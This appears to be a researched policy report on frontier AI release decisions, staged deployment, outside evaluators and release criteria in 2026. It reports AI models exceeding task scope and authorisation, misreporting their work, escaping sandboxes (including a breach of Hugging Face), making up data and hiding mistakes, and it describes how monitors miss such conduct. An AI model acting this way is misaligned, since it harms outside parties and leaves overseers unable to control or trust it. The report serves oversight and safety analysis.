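On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The tests behind the decision covered whether the model stayed within the scope of its task, whether it had authorisation for what it did, whether it told users accurately what it had done, and how well it persisted when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

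The Wall Street Journal first reported how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved in tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* recounts that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. It also failed to disclose accurately what it had and had not done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. It had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up before finishing.

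Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. Say a user asks an agent to repair a program overnight, and the agent needs a file it has no permission to open. If it stops, the work is left unfinished, but if it finds a way to open the file, it exceeds its authority. It could leave a question and do whatever else it can, but an agent that asks at every obstacle isn't much use either. Training that rewards finished tasks pushes a model to get past obstacles, and the model has to learn separately which ones are intentional limits.

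GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Sol but respected restrictions far more often in OpenAI's tests, so the trade-off doesn't always hold. Clear instructions about when to ask for approval also cut Sol's unintended outcomes in office tasks by more than half. They barely changed Astra's rate, so its remaining failures seem to have other causes.

The decision also suggests that OpenAI's standard for release is relative, in that a new model should behave about as well as the last one. The company had released GPT-6 Astra knowing that it overstepped in some replayed tasks and had attacked simulated outsiders in AISI's test. It then withheld a successor for behaving worse. A relative standard is easier to apply than an absolute one, because running two models through the same tests cancels out some of the tests' faults. But it assumes that the last model was safe enough, and a more capable model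 can do more damage at the same failure rate. Mowshowitz, writing about the next release on thezvi, argues that if tests become more misleading as models improve, similar scores mean that developers are losing ground.

That next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came seven weeks later. OpenAI found that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A similar fault was one of the reasons OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, so the company evidently accepts some regression. OpenAI's statements about GPT-6.1 Astra gave no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how much worse a model has to be before the company withholds it. Jain said the bar is particularly high for models released to users, which leaves open what OpenAI would accept in a model that only its own researchers use.

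After withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the decline and to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A better score means better behaviour if the developer has found and removed the cause, but some of the improvement will be luck if it just keeps producing new versions until one passes. If each badly behaved version has a 20% chance of passing by accident, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The developer can guard against this by writing new tests after it has chosen the version it wants to release, as OpenAI did for some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

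## Evidence from restricted use and from incidents

Even newly written tests cover only situations someone has thought of. A staged release can reveal others, because people use the model for real work before the developer decides whether to widen access. With its early language models, OpenAI found that existing benchmarks often didn't reflect the safety and misuse problems it saw in practice.

A stage of restricted use produces useful evidence only if the developer can see what the model does and can still withdraw it. The developer should also decide in advance which findings would stop the next stage. Otherwise it can explain away any finding and release the model anyway.

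### A model that OpenAI took back from its own staff

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model then misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed.

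In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site, and the model followed those instead, spending an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already copied the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

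Earlier models had stayed inside the sandbox because they gave up at the same obstacle, so their clean record was poor evidence about a model that would keep trying.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it happened to time out, so a reviewer might reasonably rate it as more severe.

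After these checks OpenAI restored limited access. The restricted stage served its purpose, because the company found the faults while it could still withdraw the model. It is harder to tell whether the company fixed them. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises the pause but warns against patching one symptom after another while the model remains willing to get round restrictions to finish a task. A developer could check for this by leaving some incidents out of the repair work and testing the model on them afterwards. If the model improved only on the incidents used for the repair, the underlying problem would still be there.

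### OpenAI's three stages

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI described a general scheme with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model can advance only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI combines four kinds of protection, which are the model's own alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. The balance between them changes from stage to stage, as set out in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report:

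| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | What OpenAI checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Sealed environments with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring | Alignment and monitorability, partly by replaying staff coding sessions |
| **Internal deployment** | The internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Further safety tests, automated attacks and alerts from internal use; outside tests for the most capable models |
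| **External deployment** | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse | No further stage, but OpenAI keeps looking for misuse and misbehaviour |

OpenAI isolates models most strictly during research because they may not have finished safety training and because they take huge numbers of actions that no one reviews individually. Research can also involve larger groups of agents than ordinary use does. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

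Internal deployment removes much of that isolation, since staff want the model to work with their code and messages. For a model that does AI research, the review before this step may therefore matter more than the review before public release. Internal use gives OpenAI a record of how the model handles real tasks. It provides much less evidence about misuse, because few employees try to get instructions for making a bioweapon from the model.

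OpenAI also stages external access by type of user, offering stronger abilities to vetted security specialists through its Daybreak programme and to vetted life scientists through Rosalind. Releases staged by date can follow each other quickly. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol for professional use on 17 November and began adding a conversational version of Sol to ChatGPT on 23 November. If OpenAI meant to use the first release to inform the second, it had six days to do so.

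### From Claude Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's staged release took longer. Starting in February 2026, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and let only selected partners use it. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June.

Partners can report faults that a developer's own staff would miss, because they use the model on different systems and for different purposes. But selected partners have contracts and reputations to protect, so months of good conduct by them are weak evidence about what happens when any paying customer can try to get past the filters. Fable 5, the model released to the public, also differs from the one the partners used, so their experience is evidence about Fable 5 only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

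Restricted use by partners also can't reveal what goes wrong inside the developer's own tests. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The problem therefore began about two months before the public release, and Anthropic disclosed it more than a month after the release.

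### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents got out, broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosted the answers to the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models included versions without the usual guardrails. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

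日本時事新聞 reports that the agents mostly ran on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A stricter rule for public releases would therefore not have prevented the attack. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, compared the attack to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

The incident disproved the claim that a sealed environment alone would contain such models. A single escape is enough to disprove it, however many earlier tests ended safely. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and now monitors every internal deployment in which a frontier model uses tools.

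OpenAI's monitoring had been patchier before. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They were told that the tests had to go as fast as possible to keep the releases on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages. If the employees' account is right, there were no alarms before July partly because OpenAI wasn't monitoring its models properly.

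OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity under its newer monitoring. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *How OpenAI is monitoring its advanced AI models*. A procedure that OpenAI described in August calls for staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of an alert. A pause at that point would have stopped the agents more than 29 hours before the breach.

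This is good evidence that the new system can catch this attack, but weaker evidence that it would catch the next one, because OpenAI built the system after studying what had happened. The test also used a recording, so it can't show how well the system would work on a live model, which might react to being watched.

### The September escape and other disclosures

A second escape, on 20 September, was an unplanned test of the monitoring. An agent in training reached the internet from an environment that should have had no access to it, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, 日本時事新聞 reports. Detection worked well, but the response was far slower than the August procedure for serious alerts would suggest. The escape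 did little harm, but agents trying to attack something could have done a lot of harm in that time.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家, and added barriers at two independent layers. The company now stops work automatically when its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, and it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Both measures depend on the monitors detecting the escape.

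Similar disclosures by Anthropic, Google and Meta suggest that the danger isn't limited to one company's security, although Frenkel and colleagues found that OpenAI had the most known cases. They counted about a dozen, including attempts to breach US government websites and cases in which models made up data or hid their mistakes.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two counts probably use different definitions. Calculating a failure rate from either would require knowing how many tasks the models did and how many failures went unnoticed. A company that reports more incidents may also be searching harder for them. OpenAI says it now investigates broken safeguards even when they caused no harm, and lets any employee propose an incident for publication.

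### What months without harm can show

Months of use without harm are good evidence that a model lacks common, visible faults. If a model deleted the wrong files once in every thousand tasks, a few hundred employees using it daily would soon notice. But months of harmless use can't rule out rare failures, for the same reason that a few hundred clean test runs can't. A model that causes a serious incident once a year on average, at random times, has about a 78% chance of getting through any three months without one. At OpenAI's recent pace of releases, a company can replace a model before it has been in use long enough to reveal such a fault.

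A period without reported incidents also gives outsiders evidence only about what the developer was monitoring. On 20 July OpenAI wrote that its long-running model had not seriously circumvented its safeguards in the several weeks since staff regained access. The next day it announced the Hugging Face incident. Both statements may well be accurate, because the first covered only one model in one setting.

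The most dangerous situations are also rare in ordinary work. A model may write code for months before anyone gives it the chance to alter its successor's training data without review. If it had goals of its own, it would have good reason to behave well until then, and its good record might be why the developer trusted it with that access. More months of routine coding would add little evidence about how it would use that access.

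Some harm causes no visible incident. Transformer describes how a model could sabotage research by changing a few numbers, burying inconvenient results or steering researchers towards dead ends. A developer that had found no sabotage would need to know how much its reviewers usually miss, and it could find out by planting known faults in its own experiments. If reviewers caught 27 out of 30, finding no real sabotage would be fairly reassuring, at least for faults of the same kind, but it would mean very little if they caught only nine.

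### Why waiting has a cost

A developer that delays a public release to gather evidence usually keeps using the model internally. If that use includes AI research, the developer is already taking one of the main risks it wants to measure. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, the company would make almost six months' worth of progress during a three-month delay. The models that outsiders can examine would fall further behind the ones its staff use, and the developer might finish studying the first model only after the next model had replaced it.

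Transformer points out that, at this stage, a malicious employee or a thief could also misuse a version of the model that lacks the safeguards customers get. Exame relays an Axios report in which OpenAI and Anthropic employees said that some unreleased models might never reach the public. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risks.

A more cautious developer could restrict how its own staff use a new model while it gathers evidence. Staff might use the model for office work and for checking older systems, and leave the next model's training code to a model they understand better. This would slow the company down. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored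 models. Still, a developer that won't accept such drawbacks can't claim that delaying a model's release also delays the risk.

### Open weights allow no such stages

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone immediate and permanent access. Before doing so, a developer can use the model internally and then sell access through an API. But much of the resulting evidence depends on protections that people who download the weights can remove. Suppose the developer's filters blocked 500 serious hacking requests during a month of API use. That would be evidence that the filters work, but also that people would ask the unfiltered model for the same help.

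Evidence of good behaviour also loses much of its value, because users can retrain the model, so the developer has to show that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. It would need to give the weights to a skilled and well-funded team, let the team remove the refusals and train the model for harmful tasks, and show that the model still couldn't cause one. It would also have to allow for tools that improve for years after release, since it couldn't withdraw the model. This would be very hard to show for a near-human-level model, because the model can already do much of the work of building its successors.

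The developer might argue instead that publication adds little danger because other open models can already do the same things. To support this, it would have to retrain both its own model and the existing ones for the harmful tasks and compare the results. A small difference would show that this release adds little danger, but not that the existing models are safe. Many such releases could also add up to a large increase in danger.

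Delaying the release of a model's weights can reduce some dangers. A developer could keep the model behind an API for a year, use it to find flaws in widely used software, and publish the weights only after people had installed the repairs. It could then test whether the model still finds ways into the repaired systems. No similar repair made in advance could stop a hostile group from using the model to build a more dangerous one.

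## Checks by outside evaluators

A developer that studies its own model decides which incidents to count and what to publish. It also stands to gain from the release, so outsiders have reason to doubt its account even when the account is accurate. Outside evaluators can check the developer's claims and look for faults its staff missed.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites.

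### Levels of access

Outside evaluators' access to a model varies widely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access to the model itself into three kinds. With black-box access, evaluators can send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and lets evaluators train it on their own data. With white-box access, they can read and change all of its internal activity. Charnock and colleagues combine these with information and time to form three levels:

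| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Black-box, including versions without refusals or filters | Topics in the training data, performance of safeguards, statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| **AL2** | Grey-box, including further training and the probability of each word | Also detailed test methods and the tools and settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
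| **AL3** | White-box | Also full internal test reports, the make-up of the training data and rules for staff access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or when release depends on the results |

A near-human-level model probably calls for AL3 access, which allows white-box methods. But Charnock and colleagues, who relied on public information, knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model. They think developers could offer AL2 access now.

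Deeper access can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a forbidden command with its next word. Evaluators with black-box access would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. With grey-box access, they could read the probability directly. They could also train the model on good demonstrations, which was the best way to restore hidden ability in the sandbagging exercise.

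Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, they can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A longer period also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model before releasing it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that they worked.

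### Tests, reviews and investigations

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave METR the final model, along with a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. A test like this provides evidence about a particular model before the developer decides whether to release it, but much less evidence about how the developer's staff use the model or whether the company's monitoring works.

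An evaluator can also review the developer's argument, which requires documents and interviews more than access to the model. In its first review of an Anthropic sabotage report, in October 2025, METR read unredacted internal material and interviewed key employees. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and the company answered more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can find a bad inference without running any tests, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey. But the reviewer depends heavily on evidence the developer has chosen. The report containing that survey relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private.

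Evaluators who spend weeks inside a company can examine evidence the developer hasn't selected. METR did this in an 11-week study at Anthropic. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week pilot at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. One flaw they found let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They could hardly have found this by querying a model from outside. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

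On-site access is of limited use to evaluators without enough time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

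### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR asked whether AI agents could intentionally cause harm inside the companies that built them. It considered what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

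METR's *Progress Report* (2025) proposed assessing each company periodically and combining the results into a public assessment of the industry. Periodic assessments can cover models that only staff use, which pre-release tests may never reach. They also don't depend on launch dates, so evaluators are under less pressure to finish before a product goes on sale.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a reader can't use the report to judge which company is most careful.

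A reader commenting on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* pointed to a footnote in which METR acknowledged that companies could leave the process silently at any time. This weakens the report as evidence about the industry, because a company that expected bad findings could have withdrawn without the public knowing. The reader added that METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

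### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, which will examine its alignment tests, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The terms below come mainly from announcements quoted by thezvi:

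| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests missed | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, subject to redaction |
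| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results, safety-case documents and approved staff | Findings, but none about models that only OpenAI uses |
| **Goodfire** | Models' internal activity during training, to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to models and systems, not defined further | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

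Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

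Critics argue that these terms give assessors less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack. Before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring, and assessors working under these terms might never have learned of the warnings. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

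OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Staff may still be reluctant to talk, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration.

The work most relevant to release decisions may come in a second assessment, which OpenAI and Transluce intend to run for about eight weeks in early 2027. Its scope would include how test results affect those decisions.

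### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's agreement, announced in mid-October, is much broader. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR can examine the company's risks, incidents and practices. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

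METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. The restriction on architecture could matter because researchers disagree about whether an architectural change made GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

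Other evaluators will have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the bottom tier and can publish without approval. Bottom-tier evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the bottom tier.

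Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get whole teams of examiners with established procedures, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A more basic difference is that a bank can't end its examiners' access if it dislikes their findings.

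### Redaction and veto

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private. Details about filters could help attackers get past them, and rivals could copy training methods. Anthropic also gave a safety reason for cutting material from METR's roughly 100-page report on the company's pace of research. It said the details would help other companies speed up.

The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Readers can't judge how long the acceleration will last without knowing its causes. Protecting a trade secret may be a good reason to withhold those details from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding them from a trusted evaluator.

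Companies also worry that evaluators will leak secrets or take them to a rival. METR (2026) restricts which programs can run on its computers, and its researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to access. These worries have some basis, because METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys and later probed its public systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information.

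A developer's veto can hide an outside evaluator's entire report, whereas a redaction removes only part of the evidence. OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. After the three-week pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

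A developer's veto over evaluators' reports can distort the evidence the public sees. Suppose four evaluators examine a dangerous model, and each independently has a 50% chance of noticing the danger. If they can all publish, the chance that at least one warns the public is about 94%. If the developer blocks every unfavourable report, the public gets no warning and has about a 94% chance of seeing at least one reassuring report. Developers could reduce this problem by announcing each review when it starts, so that people would notice if a report never appeared.

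A company can influence a report without blocking it. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, although the researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same. An evaluator that wants to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which makes it harder for a company to buy a favourable report. But it accepts free use of companies' models and needs the companies' permission to do its work.

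### Too few evaluators

If five developers each released a major model every three months, evaluators would have 20 models a year to test. At four weeks per model, a single team would need 80 weeks to test them all for just one kind of risk. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would require more people.

Money is probably no longer METR's main constraint. In late 2025 it said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million well in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Training evaluators takes longer than raising money, and they are useful only if companies give them access. Assessing each company periodically would reduce the number of separate tests, but a company could then release a new model between assessments.

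### Evaluators with legal powers

Transformer argues that voluntary testing is no longer enough, because evaluators may not be able to verify a model's safeguards and companies don't have to listen to them. OpenAI's agreements with CAISI and AISI are voluntary. In September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for independent assessments but doesn't specify how evaluators should carry them out. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for evaluators to have full independence, broad access to models and protection against retaliation.

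A government evaluator with legal powers could demand documents, interview staff in private and stay until it had finished. It could read the evidence that companies redact and publish its conclusion while keeping real trade secrets confidential. If it could also delay a release, the developer would have to answer its objections first.

Legal powers alone would not give the government enough skilled staff, and officials might be lenient with a company they see as important to national strength. The public would also have to trust the government's conclusions without seeing all the evidence, as it does now with METR's. Independent evaluators could help by checking the government's work, provided the law gave them access that neither the company nor the government could withdraw because it disliked a finding.

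## Release criteria proposed by researchers and governments

A government that can delay a release would have to say what evidence would end the delay. Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed different criteria. Some would make release depend on what the model can do, or on how well its developer can control it. Others would require only a waiting period, or only that the developer publish its reasoning.

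### Human approval for self-improvement

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing that set red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The scientists counted building a new system of similar or greater ability as self-improvement.

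Read literally, this criterion limits what a model is able to do, and testers could check it by giving a model computers and seeing whether it can train a better model alone. A looser reading requires only that a person approve each step, and that approval can become meaningless. If a model proposed 10,000 experiments a week, an employee who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 83 hours to approve them all.

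Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues tried to fill that gap in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). They proposed four safeguards for developers whose AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI research:

- Staff thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its models, even when AI does the work.
- The company can detect agents that badly misuse its computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.
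- It quickly tells its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from automated research.
- Its security can stop both insiders and outsiders from stealing critical AI software, if rapid progress to superhuman ability becomes feasible.

A reviewer could test most of these criteria. An authorised team could start a hidden training run and measure how long the monitors took to notice it. The reviewer could test understanding by planting a change in the training data and asking the responsible staff to explain the model's altered behaviour.

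A developer could pass all these tests and still have a model with dangerous goals, because the tests examine the developer more than the model. The safeguards are still worth having, since a developer without them can't rely on its other evidence. For example, if its staff don't understand how AI agents tested the new model, they can't know what a good score means.

### Strong security, and when to have it

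*The Checklist* (2024), by Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman, describes what a developer has to get right on the way to AI that could replace people in any remote job, including AI research. He asks that training make the first such models behave well enough to help with research, even if they aren't perfectly aligned, and that safeguards prevent a catastrophe if the training fails.

Bowman puts protection against sophisticated state attackers in the second of three phases, when models of this kind already exist. Critics think that is too late. A state that stole the last model of the first phase would have one nearly as good at AI research as the first models of the second, and could use it to build the next model. Security this strong also takes years to set up.

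In Bowman's defence, such security slows everyone who works under it. A developer that adopted it years early might fall behind, and Bowman also wants careful developers to stay near the frontier. One compromise is to protect the most sensitive models first. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for these models.

A stricter version of the criterion would bar anyone from using a near-human-level model, even internally, until a team with a state's resources has tried and failed to steal its weights. Few developers could meet this standard today, but the security test would come before the model could speed up the development of its successor.

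### How small a risk is small enough

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses risk thresholds, which are numerical limits on the probability of harm of a given size. Risk is closer to what people care about than a model's abilities are, but it is much harder to measure.

No country has set such a number for AI, but one can borrow from other industries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 a year. Suppose the limit gets stricter in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that killed a million people would be 20,000 times as deadly, so its chance would have to stay below

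1/5,000 × 1/20,000 = 1 in 100 million a year.

A developer that released four major models a year and divided this risk equally between them could allow each model one chance in 400 million. The imaginary safety case described earlier sets a stricter limit on events that kill at least 1,000 people than the extended British limit would, allowing one chance in ten million rather than one in 100,000.

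Nobody can show that a near-human-level model meets a limit like this, because even a convincing safety case leaves far more doubt than the limit allows. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They think regulators should set the limits.

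Putting a number on a risk can be useful even when nobody can measure the risk that precisely, because two people who both call it "very low" may mean one in 100 and one in a million. They won't discover the disagreement until they have to write down a number.

### Why some people think no evidence would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can't currently make a superhuman AI safe. They say that training shapes a model without letting anyone choose its goals. Developers can test the model only while it is too weak to take control, but it must still be safe once it is strong enough to do so, when they may have no chance to correct a mistake.

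Those who accept this argument want a ban. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

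Scientific consensus is hard to use as a release criterion because someone has to decide whose opinion counts and how many dissenters are too many. The statement also concerns AI far beyond human ability, not a model that does a researcher's job about as well as the researcher. Its supporters can answer that a company would use such a model to reach superintelligence, so a ban that began only afterwards would be useless.

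In his November essay, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. As thezvi points out, the concern about authoritarian states applies to a pause by one side, and Amodei doesn't make clear whether he would want a pause that included everybody. He also doesn't explain why Anthropic would notice in time if he were wrong about safety.

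The evidence from 2026 gives some support to both sides. Models increasingly recognise tests, as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies they would. But developers have also caught models misbehaving in less harmful ways and learned from it, so some failures have come with warning. The two sides disagree about whether the failures that matter most will also come with warning.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

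Amodei wants the law to slow the use of AI models to develop better ones, without stopping it. He proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to advance the next frontier models. According to Diario TI, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

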